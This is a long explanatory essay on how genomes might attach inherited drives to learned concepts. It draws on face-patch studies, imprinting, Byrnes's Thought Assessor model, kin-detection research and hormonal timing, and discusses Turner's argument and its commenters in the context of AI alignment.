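Most people have patches of cortex, in roughly the same places on the underside of the brain, that respond more strongly to faces than to anything else. Monkeys have similar patches. This would be very surprising if concepts had no predictable locations. The genome might build these face patches directly, or ordinary experience might produce them in the same places every time.

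Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-domain formation*, tried to separate these explanations by raising monkeys that never saw a face. Their caretakers wore welding masks. Later brain scans showed no normal face patches, though the monkeys did have patches for other categories, including hands, and a normal map of the visual field in their cortex. They also looked at hands when other monkeys would have looked at faces.

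Monkeys don't seem to be born with a finished face area. Arcaro and colleagues think the area's location depends on where monkeys look. A newborn's visual cortex already contains a map of the visual field. Monkeys look straight at faces, so images of faces keep falling on the part of the map for the centre of gaze, and the cortex connected to that part learns about them. On this account, the genome specifies the map but doesn't have to represent a face.

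An older experiment complicates their conclusion that an interest in faces is itself learned. In *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, Sugita (2008) also raised monkeys without letting them see faces, and they preferred looking at pictures of faces over pictures of objects. The two results are hard to reconcile. Sugita's could be explained by a simple inherited cue for faces, outside the cortex, which is the sort of cue Turner allows.

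People born blind provide a different test, because they have never looked at anything. Ratan Murty, Teng and colleagues (2020) scanned blind volunteers while they felt 3D-printed models of faces, hands, chairs and mazes. Their paper, *Visual experience is not necessary for the development of face-selectivity in the lateral fusiform gyrus*, reports that part of the cortex in the usual place for a face area responded more to the faces than to the other objects. Gaze can't have determined that location, and the researchers suspect that long-range connections to other parts of the brain did, because those connections had a similar pattern in blind and sighted people.

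Both experiments are consistent with the idea that long-range connections determine where a face area can form, while experience determines whether it forms. The monkeys had no normal experience of faces, whereas blind people at least know their own faces by touch, which might explain the different results. This would be a case of convergent learning, with the genome narrowing down the location in advance. The explanation is a guess because it relies on comparing monkeys with people.

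Work on infants suggests that such areas form early. Kosakowski and colleagues (2022), in *Selective responses to faces, scenes, and bodies in the ventral visual pathway of infants*, scanned babies in their first year and found regions that responded most strongly to faces, to scenes or to bodies, in much the same places as in adults. O'Doherty and colleagues (2026), in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months of age*, scanned awake two-month-olds looking at pictures of familiar kinds of animal and object, and found that the pattern of activity in this part of the cortex differed between categories.

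Two-month-old babies can't name things or reliably reach for them, so neither skill can create these categories. But they have already spent two months looking at things, and Arcaro's monkeys show that early experience can matter a great deal. A scan at that age can't distinguish a category that was present at birth from one the baby learned in its first few weeks. Patterns of activity could also differ because cats and trees differ in shape and texture, even if the baby has no concept of either.

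This evidence goes against the strongest version of Turner's third step, because some learned content is found in a predictable region of the brain. The experiments on monkeys and blind people came before both Turner's essay and the main objections to it, and the discussion would have been better if someone had mentioned them.

### From a region to a single concept

A predictable region might be enough for a crude detector. Suppose the genome builds a connection from the face area to the hypothalamus that adds up the face area's activity. The circuit would fire when a face was in view. It might also fire, more weakly, when someone thought about a face, because O'Craven and Kanwisher found in 2000 that imagining faces activates the face area too. Turner's argument seems not to allow for this, since the trigger would be a thought rather than a signal from the senses.

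But such a circuit would react to the postman as much as to a spouse. To pick out one person, it would have to distinguish between patterns of activity within the region, and these patterns differ from brain to brain. Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2011) showed this in *A common, high-dimensional model of the representational space in human ventral temporal cortex*. They scanned people watching a feature film, then tried to tell what one person was looking at from patterns recorded in other people. This worked fairly poorly when they lined up the brains by anatomy. It worked about as well as using the person's own recordings once they had calculated a separate rotation for each person to match that person's patterns to everyone else's.

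So people seem to arrange visual categories in a similar way relative to each other, but each brain encodes them in its own way. This is relevant to a suggestion by one of Turner's commenters that the genome could locate where concepts will form using two predictable things, which are where basic sensations such as "something hot is touching my elbow" will register and how closely related different concepts are. The commenter cited Codenames, a game that depends on players agreeing about which words go together.

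The geometry behind this suggestion is sound. If you know all the distances between a set of points on a flat sheet, you know their arrangement, except that the whole set could be shifted, rotated or reflected. If you also know the positions of three points that aren't in a line, you can work out where all the rest are. In *d* dimensions, you need *d* + 1 such points. Sensations with fixed places in the brain could serve as these known points.

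Haxby's results support the idea that people share the distances, at least for things they see. But the researchers had to calculate each person's rotation from that person's responses to an entire film. A genome would need to build a mechanism in the brain that did the same, and nobody in the discussion described one. Brain scans also average over many thousands of neurons at each point, so the real differences between brains are bound to be finer than the ones Haxby measured.

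A different commenter proposed that the genome might carry a few compressed examples of trees and, once the brain had matured, connect a circuit to whichever neuron responded to them most strongly. The examples could be quite rough, because they would only have to single out the tree neuron from the others. The commenter called this a "dumb example" and didn't think evolution had really done it for trees. But it does show that step 4 of Turner's argument is too strong, because a circuit could find the neuron for a concept by what that neuron responds to, without any advance information about where it is.

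Turner agreed that this was possible in theory, but he compared it to ideas in AI alignment that nobody can immediately refute and that usually fail when tried. His doubt seems fair for death, which has no appearance for a genome to store examples of. The commenter suggested identifying death by its relations to pain, illness and unconsciousness instead, but Turner replied that several of those concepts are just as inaccessible. The proposal is much more plausible for things with a typical look, sound or smell, because the examples could be sensory cues.

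### The argument from congenital blindness

Turner had anticipated that concepts might form in predictable places relative to those learned earlier. Perhaps everyone learns edges first, then shapes, then people. An inherited circuit could then check the place where the concept of a person should be.

Turner thought blindness ruled this out. People who were blind from birth have very different functional areas in their brains, so their concept of a person is presumably in a different place relative to the rest of the brain. A circuit wired to the usual place would miss it. If that circuit were what made people care about others, blind people would care less about others, and Turner assumed they don't. He concluded that there is probably no such circuit, and that if there is one, it doesn't explain why people care about each other. In the comments, he called this argument decisive.

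The commenter who had proposed using distances disagreed, arguing that Turner's evidence was about the brain's physical layout, and that nobody understands well enough how that layout relates to what the brain computes. The differences in blind people might leave both the concept of a person and the process that checks for it unchanged, just as a program can move to another part of a computer's memory and run exactly as before, as long as whatever uses it can still find it.

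This reply is correct, but Turner doubts that its condition, "so long as whatever uses it can still find it", would be met. For the circuit to keep working, the connections that check for the concept would have to move with it. They might, if the same long-range wiring guides both, but the commenter offered no evidence that it does.

The results of Ratan Murty and colleagues are a more serious problem for Turner, because they show that at least one socially important area is in the same place in blind people as in everyone else. Turner was right that the overall layout changes, since large parts of a blind person's visual cortex take on other jobs, such as touch and language, but that doesn't mean everything moves. Still, recognizing a face by touch is very different from having the concept of a person, which might be somewhere else or spread across much of the cortex.

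The argument also overlooks the possibility that blind people have normal feelings for others because evolution provided more than one route to them. If sight, voice and touch can each produce attachment on their own, losing sight would do no obvious harm, even if a circuit that depends on vision produces much of the attachment in sighted people. Turner could reasonably say that such a circuit wouldn't explain attachment in blind people, but it doesn't follow that the circuit doesn't exist.

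### What it means to specify something directly

Some of the disagreement was about words. Richard Ngo complained that the essay made very strong claims about things being "inaccessible" and "intractable". He said people might disagree about whether a given method is roundabout or specifies something directly. He couldn't tell whether he disagreed with Turner's view or only with how Turner had put it. Turner said he had considered using "seem" in the title but decided against it.

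He later gave a clearer definition, using the sunk cost fallacy as his example. The genome directly specifies the fallacy if it specifies circuitry that will eventually fire in sunk-cost situations and influence the person's decisions. If the genome specifies the brain's broad structure, the learning process and some reward circuits, and the brain comes to commit the fallacy as a result, the fallacy is not directly specified, even if every human brain commits it.

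This was a reply to a commenter who was almost certainly Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematics of AI alignment. The commenter's proposals drew on infra-Bayesian physicalism, which AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) attributes to her and Alexander Appel. Kosoy thought that people inherit a coarse model of the world, that experience fills in the details, and that reward depends on a few basic concepts in the inherited model, such as "other humans". If she is right, the problem of finding a learned concept doesn't arise for the basic ones, because they are inherited.

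Her proposal is an alternative to learning from scratch, but Arcaro's experiment counts somewhat against it. If monkeys inherited a concept of other monkeys, one might expect it to include faces. However, the concept might not include faces, and it needn't be in the cortex.

Kosoy also argued that "directly specified" has no clear meaning. If all human brains converge on some way of working, then in effect the genome specifies it. She suggested asking how much a property of the brain depends on genes and how much on surroundings, and gave the question a mathematical form. Let G be the set of possible genomes, E the set of environments and B the set of brains. A function f gives the brain that results from a particular genome *g* and environment *e*, and a function h picks out the property of interest, such as how much the person wants power:

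p = h(f(g, e))

One can then compare how much information *g* carries about *p* with how much *e* does. The standard measure is mutual information. For the genome it is

I(G; P) = H(P) − H(P | G)

where H(P) is how uncertain you are about someone's property before you know anything about them, in bits, and H(P | G) is how uncertain you still are once you know their genome. The measure for the environment works the same way.

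Suppose a gene has two equally common versions, there are two equally common kinds of upbringing, and the version a person has is unrelated to their upbringing.

| How the property arises | Information from the gene | Information from upbringing |
|---|---|---|
| The gene alone decides it | 1 bit | 0 |
| Upbringing alone decides it | 0 | 1 bit |
| It appears only when version A meets upbringing 2, or version B meets upbringing 1 | 0 | 0 |
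| Everyone has it | 0 | 0 |

In the third case, the gene and the upbringing together fully determine the outcome, but neither is informative alone. The last case is a bigger problem here, because if everyone has a property, there is no uncertainty for a gene to reduce. The measure is therefore zero for breathing and for any universal human emotion. It can explain why people differ in how easily they fall in love, but not where the ability to do so comes from.

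Kosoy's other suggestion avoids this problem. She proposed asking whether it is harder to change the property by changing the genome or by changing the environment, with difficulty measured by the fraction of genomes or environments that would produce the change. This works for universal properties because it includes people who could exist but don't. But the answer depends heavily on which hypothetical genomes and environments you include, since almost every random string of DNA would fail to build a brain and almost every possible environment would kill a baby.

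She tentatively thought that genes account for most of what matters, since people are broadly similar. She accepted that children who grow up without human contact have serious mental problems, but guessed that this is mainly because they lack language rather than values. She admitted it was hard to be sure.

Pope objected that people can come to think in a certain way without the genome specifying it. If a way of thinking is simple and useful, many different learning processes will probably arrive at it. Kosoy would count that as genetic and Turner would not, but neither is mistaken about the brain. Kosoy's functions describe how much genes influence the outcome, whereas Turner's definition concerns how they influence it. Turner's definition is more useful for deciding whether love is an override, because an override needs an inherited trigger and an inherited response, and we can't tell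 from a measure of total genetic influence whether love has both.

### Looking for genes with isolated effects

Another commenter suggested avoiding the argument about definitions by studying the effects of genes rather than the circuits the genome builds. Researchers would look for a gene that changes one item on Turner's list and nothing else observable without a brain scan. If a gene's only effect was to make people think differently about seeking power, the genome would evidently have fine control over that concept, however indirect the mechanism. The commenter thought the hard part would be showing that the gene had no other effects.

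Pope replied that he and Turner weren't arguing for an extreme form of "blank-slatism" and had never denied that genes make people more or less inclined to seek power. They wanted to know what mechanism the genome uses, because AI developers who face the same problem might be able to copy it. Finding a gene with an isolated effect would not identify that mechanism.

The search would still be worth doing, but either result would be hard to interpret. Most genes affect several traits, so a real detector for thoughts about power could easily depend on genes that also affect sleep or appetite, and then no gene would have an isolated effect. A gene could also have an isolated effect without involving a detector. The region of the genome that makes burrowing mice more likely to dig an escape tunnel has about as isolated an effect on behaviour as any, but it may only change how long they keep digging.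 That effect doesn't show that the mouse has a concept of escape, let alone that its genome can point to one.

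## How inherited circuits come to respond to learned concepts

Even if a genome can't specify where in the brain a concept will form, it could still build a circuit that connects to the concept after the brain has learned it. Some birds do something like this within a day of hatching. It is harder to establish whether people do it too, and for which concepts.

### Goslings that follow boots

In Mayr's example, a newly hatched goose takes the first moving object it can follow as its parent. Biologists call this filial imprinting, and Konrad Lorenz made it famous in the 1930s with goslings that followed him. The gosling starts with a crude detector that responds to anything fairly large moving nearby. While the detector is firing, the gosling learns what that object looks like. After a short critical period the learning mostly stops, and the gosling then stays close to whatever it has learned.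 In a nest that is nearly always its mother, but goslings away from the nest have imprinted on boots and boxes.

Eckhard Hess tested mallard ducklings in the 1950s and found that they imprinted most strongly between 13 and 16 hours after hatching. They also imprinted more strongly on an object if they had to work to keep up with it.

Experiments on chicks support the division between an inherited detector and a learned target. In *Visually inexperienced chicks exhibit spontaneous preference for biological motion patterns*, Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005) found that newly hatched chicks that had never seen anything preferred dots that moved like the joints of a walking hen to dots that moved at random. They liked dots that moved like a walking cat just as much, so the detector is crude. In *Predispositions and preferences*, Horn and McCabe (1984) reported that damage to a small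 region of the chick's forebrain largely abolished a learned preference for a red box but had much less effect on a preference for a stuffed hen. The learned target therefore seems to be stored in a different place from the inherited preference.

The critical period for imprinting is somewhat flexible. Chicks raised in the dark stay ready to imprint for longer, and a chick that has imprinted on a box can sometimes switch its attachment to a hen after spending enough time with one.

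The detector can be this crude because of where the gosling hatches. Let *p* be the share of the large moving things around it that are its mother, *h* the chance that the detector fires at her, and *f* the chance that it fires at something else. The share of firings that the mother causes is

hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

Suppose a mediocre detector fires 90% of the time when the mother is present (*h* = 0.9) and 30% of the time for other large moving things (*f* = 0.3). These numbers are invented. If 95% of the large moving things a chick sees are its mother, she causes 98% of the firings. If only 5% are, as on a busy farm, she causes 14%. The genome can omit much of the information needed to identify the mother because most large moving things near the nest are her.

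### Proxy matching

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain on LessWrong, thinks imprinting is one example of a general method he called proxy matching in a comment on Turner's essay *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*. A proxy is a simple cue that usually accompanies the target, which is the thing selection favoured responding to. The genome builds a circuit that detects the proxy, and during some phase of learning this circuit fires at the same times as the learned circuit for the target. The brain uses this match to find the learned circuit, which then takes over from the proxy circuit.

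The proxy only has to distinguish the target from the other things the brain is learning about at the time. A chick's detector couldn't distinguish its mother from another hen, but it doesn't need to if no other hen is nearby while the chick is learning.

A circuit that learns from a crude detector can end up more accurate than the detector, depending on the kind of mistakes the detector makes. If a bad cat detector sometimes fires at cushions and sometimes at shoes, its mistakes have little in common, so a learner that looks for what most of the examples share will still learn to recognise cats. If the detector fires at every fox, the learner will come to respond to foxes too. Cannell suspects that the cortex also uses its own model of what kinds of things exist to reject odd objects that trigger the detector.

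He applied the idea to much of human emotion. Very loud sounds and large, fast movements could serve as signs of danger before a child learns what is dangerous. Anger, which he thinks evolved to punish people who wrong us, must rely on a cue that is easily triggered by mistake, because people get angry with inanimate objects. Jealousy might need two steps. Attraction would first fix a person's attention on someone, and cues such as smiling, laughter and touching would then indicate that this someone is interested in somebody else.

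People do kick printers, but that is weak evidence for an inherited proxy because the behaviour could be learned. A child who has got her way by shouting at people might try shouting at things as well. The two-step account of jealousy has a different weakness, since errors compound with each step. If each step finds the right target 90% of the time and the failures are independent, two steps work 81% of the time and five steps 59%.

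Turner's main objection was that every proxy he could think of seemed implausible. He asked what cue could pick out the concept of being cheated reliably enough to explain why people care so much about punishing cheats. Cannell conceded that proxy matching is only reasonably reliable, and only if a child's early surroundings are fairly normal, but pointed out that the same is true of imprinting.

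### Learning to predict a hardcoded signal

Steven Byrnes has worked out in more detail how a brain could do the matching. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* summarizes his model as a mostly hardcoded Steering Subsystem that trains a Learning Subsystem with rewards and with supervisory signals that give it the right answer to learn. The supporter of Byrnes's model who wrote about it for Asterisk had made a similar proposal in 2016, that evolution built many specific training signals, each of which might teach a different part of the cortex.

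Rewards only indicate how well things are going, whereas a supervisory signal can be about one thing, such as cringing. Byrnes proposes that each of many hardcoded signals has a Thought Assessor, a learned circuit that predicts what the signal is about to do.

1. It receives a large sample of whatever is active in the world model at that moment, including thoughts.
2. It predicts how strongly the hardcoded signal will fire.
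3. The signal fires or doesn't, and the Thought Assessor adjusts its connections to make a better prediction next time.
4. It sends each prediction to the Steering Subsystem along a connection that the genome has specified.

A simple version of the arithmetic resembles the reward rule. Let *xᵢ* be 1 if item *i* in the world model is active and 0 if it isn't, and let *wᵢ* be the strength of its connection. The prediction is P = Σ wᵢxᵢ. When the signal arrives with strength *s*, each connection changes by

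Δwᵢ = α(s − P)xᵢ

Suppose a dog barks in a girl's face in the kitchen, and the noise sets off an inherited fright signal of strength 1. "Dog" and "kitchen" are both active, their connections start at 0, and α is 0.4, so both connections rise to 0.4. The next day she goes into the kitchen and there is no dog. The Thought Assessor predicts 0.4, but no fright signal follows, so the connection from "kitchen" falls to 0.24. After two more quiet visits it is down to about 0.09. The connection from "dog" stays at 0.4 until a second dog frightens her in the park, which raises it to 0.64.

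The genome needs to specify where the fright signal comes from and where the prediction goes, but not which inputs will represent "dog", because their link to fright is learned. Byrnes argues that this would work even if the inputs were scrambled. He thinks all the visual signals that reach the amygdala, a region deep in the brain that is important for learned fear, pass through at least one stage with random connections. That randomness would ruin a hardcoded dog detector without affecting learning, and it is one of his reasons for expecting to find the crude inherited detectors in the brainstem.

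In Byrnes's model, the Steering Subsystem can act on a strong prediction of a signal without waiting for the signal. The girl's heart will therefore beat faster when she lies in bed thinking about the dog. Turner's argument seemed to rule out this kind of hardcoded response to a thought. The response also meets the working test for an override, which requires only one inherited trigger and allows others to be learned.

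Byrnes imagines that a gosling has a Thought Assessor for "mother". During the critical period, the optic tectum, a visual area in the midbrain, detects something roughly mother-like and sends a signal that trains the Thought Assessor to recognize whatever the gosling is looking at. When the period ends, the error signal goes to zero, so the Thought Assessor stops changing. Its output then rewards the gosling for being near the mother and for planning to get back to her.

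Byrnes presents this as practice in thinking about the algorithm and admits to knowing very little about geese. The Thought Assessor probably doesn't stop learning permanently, given the chicks that transferred from a box to a hen. A reader pointed out that a fixed Thought Assessor should also get worse over time, because the mother's appearance and the gosling's world model both change as the gosling sees more of her. Byrnes suggested that it could keep training itself on anything it was already 95% sure about, but he wasn't confident that this would keep it from drifting into responding to noise. Alternatively, an older goose might switch to a different mechanism, such as a wish to be near geese it knows well.

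Another critic asked why people don't become afraid of everything nearby when something frightens them. If a spider drops onto an exercise bike in a dark basement, why don't they come to fear exercise bikes? Byrnes first answered that attention shifts about ten times a second and the spider draws it, so most of the learning happens while the person is thinking about the spider. He then accepted that the bike also becomes frightening, but too slightly to notice, and that the effect disappears after a few harmless encounters with bikes. The same thing happened with the kitchen in the example. This answer is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test because an effect too small to notice looks the same as no effect.

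### The 2026 version and its evidence

Fear of dogs is fairly easy to explain because dogs bark. Social feelings are harder to explain because an insult can be spoken quietly. Byrnes proposes a different kind of cue for these feelings. The thoughts "He is being punched in the stomach" and "I am being punched in the stomach" have a good deal in common, so a Thought Assessor that has learned to predict cringing from the second will respond weakly to the first. The Steering Subsystem then receives a brief signal that somebody else is in a certain state, and an inherited circuit could respond to that signal with sympathy or satisfaction.

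One problem is that the Thought Assessor should soon unlearn this, because seeing someone else get punched doesn't hurt. Byrnes answers that the brain lowers the learning rate whenever a person isn't attending to their own feelings, so the mistaken predictions go uncorrected.

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), a preprint whose third version came out in May, presents the current version of the theory. The theory combines visual detectors in the superior colliculus (the mammalian counterpart of the optic tectum), supervised learning in the amygdala, and brainstem signals that direct attention and change learning rates. The preprint describes this account as a sketch, and the post of the same title describes it as a hypothesis about what the solution might generally look like.

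There is good evidence from animals for some of the components. Yilmaz and Meister (2013), in *Rapid innate defensive responses of mice to looming visual stimuli*, found that mice flee or freeze when a dark disc expands overhead, like an approaching bird of prey, and later experiments traced the response to the superior colliculus. Rats need the amygdala to learn to freeze at a sound that precedes a shock. The way Byrnes puts the components together remains conjecture. Nobody has found a human Thought Assessor for a particular social feeling, or shown that learning rates drop at the moments when his account of sympathy requires it. He would like to see studies that trace the connections of specific cell groups in the hypothalamus and brainstem and then switch those groups on or off. Such studies are mostly impossible in people, and the hypothalamus is hard to see in a brain scanner because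 it is small and deep.

Byrnes doubts that people have a separate inherited reaction to each facial expression, partly because blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. His theory accounts for this better than one based on inherited responses to faces. A blind person can still learn from a voice that someone is in pain, and the overlap with their own pain would trigger the inherited circuit.

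### Signals from the body

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, thought Turner had overlooked the signals the cortex receives through interoception, the sense of the body's internal state. These signals come from control systems that regulated animals' temperature and food supply, and helped them avoid danger, long before any animal had a cortex. When the cortex evolved, it could be connected to these systems, which already specified most of what mattered.

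Kulveit explains this with predictive processing, a theory in which the brain predicts its inputs and tries to reduce its errors. It can usually do this by changing the prediction. But suppose the genome fixes one prediction, such as "I am not hungry". When the stomach is empty, that prediction is wrong, and the brain can correct the error only by getting the person to eat. The brain then learns a lot about bread and shops because these help make the prediction come true. Kulveit thinks this allows the genome to specify sex or love of family fairly easily.

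A later comment, probably also his, offers a demonstration anyone can try. If you think about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon, your body will start to prepare for a fight. Turner asked whether this was known to work the way the comment claimed. He had already agreed that evolution had older bodily systems to build on, but he couldn't see how they helped with love of family in particular.

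The demonstration shows that thoughts can drive old bodily circuits, but not that predictive processing connected them, because a Thought Assessor trained on frightening experiences would produce the same racing heart. Kulveit's proposal is more useful as a reminder that inherited cues include bodily states as well as sights, sounds and smells. A full stomach or a hormone surge is as available to the genome as a pattern of light. But bodily cues are vague. A mugger, a flight of stairs and too much coffee all make the heart race, so the brain has to work out the cause from the situation and can easily get it wrong.

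### Examples that a concept must fit

Leo Gao, an AI researcher, apparently made the earlier suggestion that a genome might find the "tree" neuron by carrying a few compressed pictures of trees. His general point was that you can identify a concept by listing things it must fit, without defining it.

Pope objected that human concepts vary too much for this to work, since different cultures have very different ideas of death. Gao replied that the variation doesn't matter if the concepts agree on the important cases. Someone who believes in ghosts still expects a dead lion to stop attacking and a dead person to have much less influence on the world. The genome only has to pick out whichever concept in a given brain fits best, even if that concept includes ghosts. The match becomes unreliable in cases the examples don't cover, and Gao thought this explained why people's ideas of death or happiness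 diverge in unfamiliar situations.

Gao didn't describe a mechanism for the search, but *The Ungrounded Alignment Problem* (2024) demonstrates one in a simple artificial system. A network received the characters of a text as unlabelled images, in an unknown font or with scrambled pixels. Its designers couldn't predict where in the network each letter would be represented, but they knew how often each pair of letters occurs together in English, and they gave it only those frequencies. This was enough to match the learned categories to letters, and so to recognize trigger words the designers had chosen in advance.

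That is a counterexample to the claim that nobody can specify a response to a learned concept before training. The paper suggests that a drive for social acceptance might be innate in a similar way, but presents its result only as a demonstration of how this is possible in principle. The step from letters to people is very large, because English has 26 letters with stable, well-known statistics, while a brain has a vast number of concepts. A genome would have to encode both the table of relations between concepts and the machinery for matching learned concepts to it.

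Another commenter proposed that the genome could identify a child's family by storing the face the child sees most often, or the faces of people who smell like amniotic fluid. In reply, Turner's side accepted that a genome could do this but doubted that it would be locating the concept of family. Research on siblings provides a good test of that distinction.

### Growing up together

Mating with a sibling is risky because close relatives often carry the same harmful genes, and a child who inherits two copies may be ill. Helping a sibling, on the other hand, can spread one's own genes. In the biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping a relative when

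rb > c

where *b* is the benefit to the relative, *c* is the cost to the helper and *r* is their relatedness, which is 0.5 for full siblings. Either way, it would be useful to know who one's siblings are. But genes aren't visible, so a brain would have to use proxies.

In 1891, the Finnish anthropologist Edward Westermarck suggested that people who live closely together in early childhood come to find the idea of sex with each other unappealing. This is now called the Westermarck effect. In most families it would apply to siblings, but it should also apply to unrelated children who grow up together, and two societies have provided a natural test of this.

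On Israeli kibbutzim, children of about the same age used to live together in communal houses, apart from their parents. The sociologist Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages among people who grew up this way and found only 14 between members of the same peer group. None of those couples had been together throughout their first six years.

The count of 14 is weaker evidence on its own than textbooks often imply, because its significance depends on how many marriages within a peer group we should expect. Suppose everyone chose at random from 1,000 eligible people, 8 of whom were from their own peer group. Then 0.8% of marriages, or about 22, would be within the group, and 14 is not much lower. These figures are invented, though, and the expected number would be much higher if we accounted for people usually marrying someone they already know.

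Taiwan provides a better test because the couples had little choice. Some families there used to adopt a baby girl and raise her with the son she would later marry. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf studied 14,402 marriages using household registers and reported the results in *Sexual Attraction and Childhood Association* (1995). Couples who had grown up together had fewer children and divorced considerably more often than couples who met as adults. Adopted daughters were often poor and badly treated, which could ruin a marriage without any sexual aversion. But Wolf pointed out that girls adopted after early childhood had noticeably better marriages. That is hard to explain by status alone, although families might also have treated girls who arrived later differently.

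*The architecture of human kin detection* (Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides, 2007) surveyed about 600 people to test two cues that people might use to recognise siblings. One was seeing their own mother care for the sibling as a newborn, which is very good evidence of relatedness but available only to the older child. The other was the number of years the two had lived together before adulthood. The researchers compared these cues with how much people helped the sibling (including whether they would donate a kidney), how disgusted they were by the idea of sex with the sibling, and how wrong they thought sibling incest was in other people.

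More years together went with more help, stronger disgust and stronger moral disapproval, but mainly among those who had not seen the sibling as a newborn with their mother. The researchers concluded that the brain combines the cues into a single estimate of relatedness, which affects both generosity and sexual aversion. When the better cue, seeing the newborn with the mother, is available, years together have little effect on the estimate.

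This pattern is more informative than a simple correlation because, if living together merely made people fond of each other, the number of years together should matter for older siblings too. But the study relied on what people reported about their own families, and researchers can't randomly assign children to siblings. Older and younger siblings also differ in other ways. For example, the older one often has to look after the younger. Sznycer and colleagues (2016), including Lieberman, found that the same two cues affected generosity in samples from California, Hawaii, Dominica, Belgium and Argentina, so at least that part of the result doesn't depend on one group of students.

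The kibbutz evidence is more disputed. *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion* (Shor and Simchai, 2009) reports interviews with 60 people who had grown up in communal houses. They showed little sign of sexual aversion, and many remembered being attracted to someone in their group. Shor and Simchai thought that the closeness of the group discouraged people from acting on this attraction. *Kinship on the Kibbutz* (Lieberman and Lobel, 2012) reports a later survey of former kibbutz children, in which those who had spent longer with a peer were more averse to sex with that peer and more willing to help them. The studies disagree less than they seem to, because people may be attracted to some of their childhood companions and still be less attracted, on average, to those they lived with longest. Such a tendency would be much weaker and less reliable than the switch that some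 popular accounts describe.

Fraley and Marks (2010) challenged the theory more directly in *Westermarck, Freud, and the Incest Taboo*. People rated strangers' faces as more attractive after a photograph of their opposite-sex parent had flashed up too briefly to notice. They also preferred faces that researchers had blended with their own, but found a face less attractive when they believed it contained some of their features. This suggests that knowing someone is kin causes some of the aversion that Westermarck attributed to growing up together. It can't explain all of it, because the couples in Taiwan knew they weren't related. Lieberman and her colleagues replied that liking a slightly familiar face is different from being sexually attracted to a sibling.

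Growing up together probably reduces attraction, and the Taiwanese marriages are the best evidence for it. It's less clear that the genome specifies a circuit for this, and nobody has found one. But the effect depends on two particular cues, one of which replaces the other, as one would expect from such a circuit, and ordinary familiarity doesn't easily explain that.

The sibling case also shows that a proxy can attach an inherited response to a particular person without attaching it to the concept of a sister. A man who grew up with an unrelated girl may feel no attraction to her, although he knows she isn't his sister. If he first meets his real sister at thirty, the theory predicts no such aversion, even though he knows who she is. The response depends on his having learned to recognize the girl he grew up with, since his genes could hardly have specified her appearance.

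### The remaining dispute about proxies

Turner and Pope accepted imprinting and similar mechanisms from the start, because these rely on the sensory cues that Turner's argument exempts. Pope expected such mechanisms to fail quickly for more abstract concepts.

Imprinting starts when a gosling's innate detector responds to a moving shape. The detector trains another circuit, which comes to respond to one particular goose. In Byrnes's model, the trained circuit can also respond to a thought when there is nothing to see. An innate response can therefore become linked to something the animal has learned, without the genome specifying where the brain will store it.

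By Turner's own definition of "directly specified", as he applied it to the sunk cost fallacy, the genome directly specifies a response to the mother, because it builds a circuit that will eventually fire when she appears. Turner would presumably answer this objection by saying that the circuit responds to whatever trained it, which might be a boot instead of the mother. Kulveit was unsure whether his own proposal counted as direct or indirect.

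A more substantial disagreement is about what the proxy connects to. One commenter described two possibilities. The proxy might identify a learned concept, which then feeds directly into inherited circuits, as in Byrnes's model of the gosling. Or the proxy might produce reward, and the animal forms the concept because the concept helps it get more reward. The commenter expected both to happen and thought Turner and Pope were mainly exploring the second. Another commenter suggested that the proxy comes first and the concept forms around it, in which case the genome doesn't need a way to find the concept.

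An experiment on rats bears on the first two possibilities. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) taught rats that the appearance of a certain lever meant a squirt of disgustingly salty water in the mouth, and the rats learned to keep away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats crave salt for the first time. When the lever next appeared, the rats went straight to it and nibbled it, before tasting any salt in their new state. A rat that had stored only an estimate of past reward, like V in the simple learning rule, would have kept away until new experience changed that estimate. Some inherited salt circuit evidently had access to what the lever predicted and could change the lever's value at once.

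This favours the first possibility, at least for salt in rats. It also means that inherited drives can control responses to learned cues without the animal learning anything new about those cues. However, the lever is still closely tied to a taste, and a genome can specify a response to taste about as easily as to any sensory cue.

Researchers disagree about how far a chain of cues can extend. Cannell and Byrnes think it can reach jealousy or guilt, with each learned response serving as the cue for the next. Turner and Pope think most such concepts develop through general learning, which inherited rewards steer in useful directions. Neither side has an example involving an abstract concept that is as well supported as the chick's preference for a red box. A romantic partner is a much easier target than an abstract concept, since a partner has a face, a voice and a smell, and is usually close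 by.

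## How a drive can be inherited and appear only later in life

A gosling is ready to imprint within a day of hatching. People take about ten years or more to feel sexual desire, and often much longer to want children. This delay doesn't show that people learn these wants, because men take just as long to grow beards, which nobody learns to do. A genome can delay an effect without representing a person's age or circumstances.

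One way is to let something run down. Suppose certain cells contain a protein that keeps a gene switched off, and they lose 2% of what remains each month. If the gene comes on when only 5% of the protein is left, the delay is

ln(0.05) / ln(0.98) ≈ 148 months

or a little over twelve years. The genome specifies a rate of loss and a threshold, and the twelve years follow from those. The example is invented, and real delays are more complicated, but some of them do involve proteins that hold a gene inactive. Most also involve hormones.

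### Hormones before birth and in adulthood

Hormones travel through the blood and affect only cells with a matching receptor. In 1959, Charles Phoenix and colleagues injected pregnant guinea pigs with testosterone, the main male sex hormone. When the daughters grew up, they behaved sexually like males, according to *Sex Differences in the Development of the Rodent Corticolimbic System*. Testosterone didn't have this effect on adult females that had developed without it.

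Phoenix and colleagues proposed that the hormone has two effects. Their new idea was that before birth it permanently organizes the circuits for mating. In adulthood it activates those circuits. *Steinach and Young, Discoverers of the Effects of Estrogen* explains that researchers already knew this second effect was temporary, because hormones restored sexual behaviour in adult animals without ovaries or testes only for as long as the treatment lasted.

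A circuit can form before birth and do very little until puberty, when the hormone that activates it rises. The genome doesn't need a separate timer for each behaviour, because one hormone can activate many circuits at once.

The distinction between organizing and activating is less clear than it first seemed. *Oxytocin during Development* notes that researchers have since added puberty as another period when hormones can organize the brain, and have extended the idea to other hormones. The distinction is also hard to apply to people. Guinea pig mating consists largely of a few fixed postures, so the experiment doesn't show that a hormone could organize anything as varied as human courtship.

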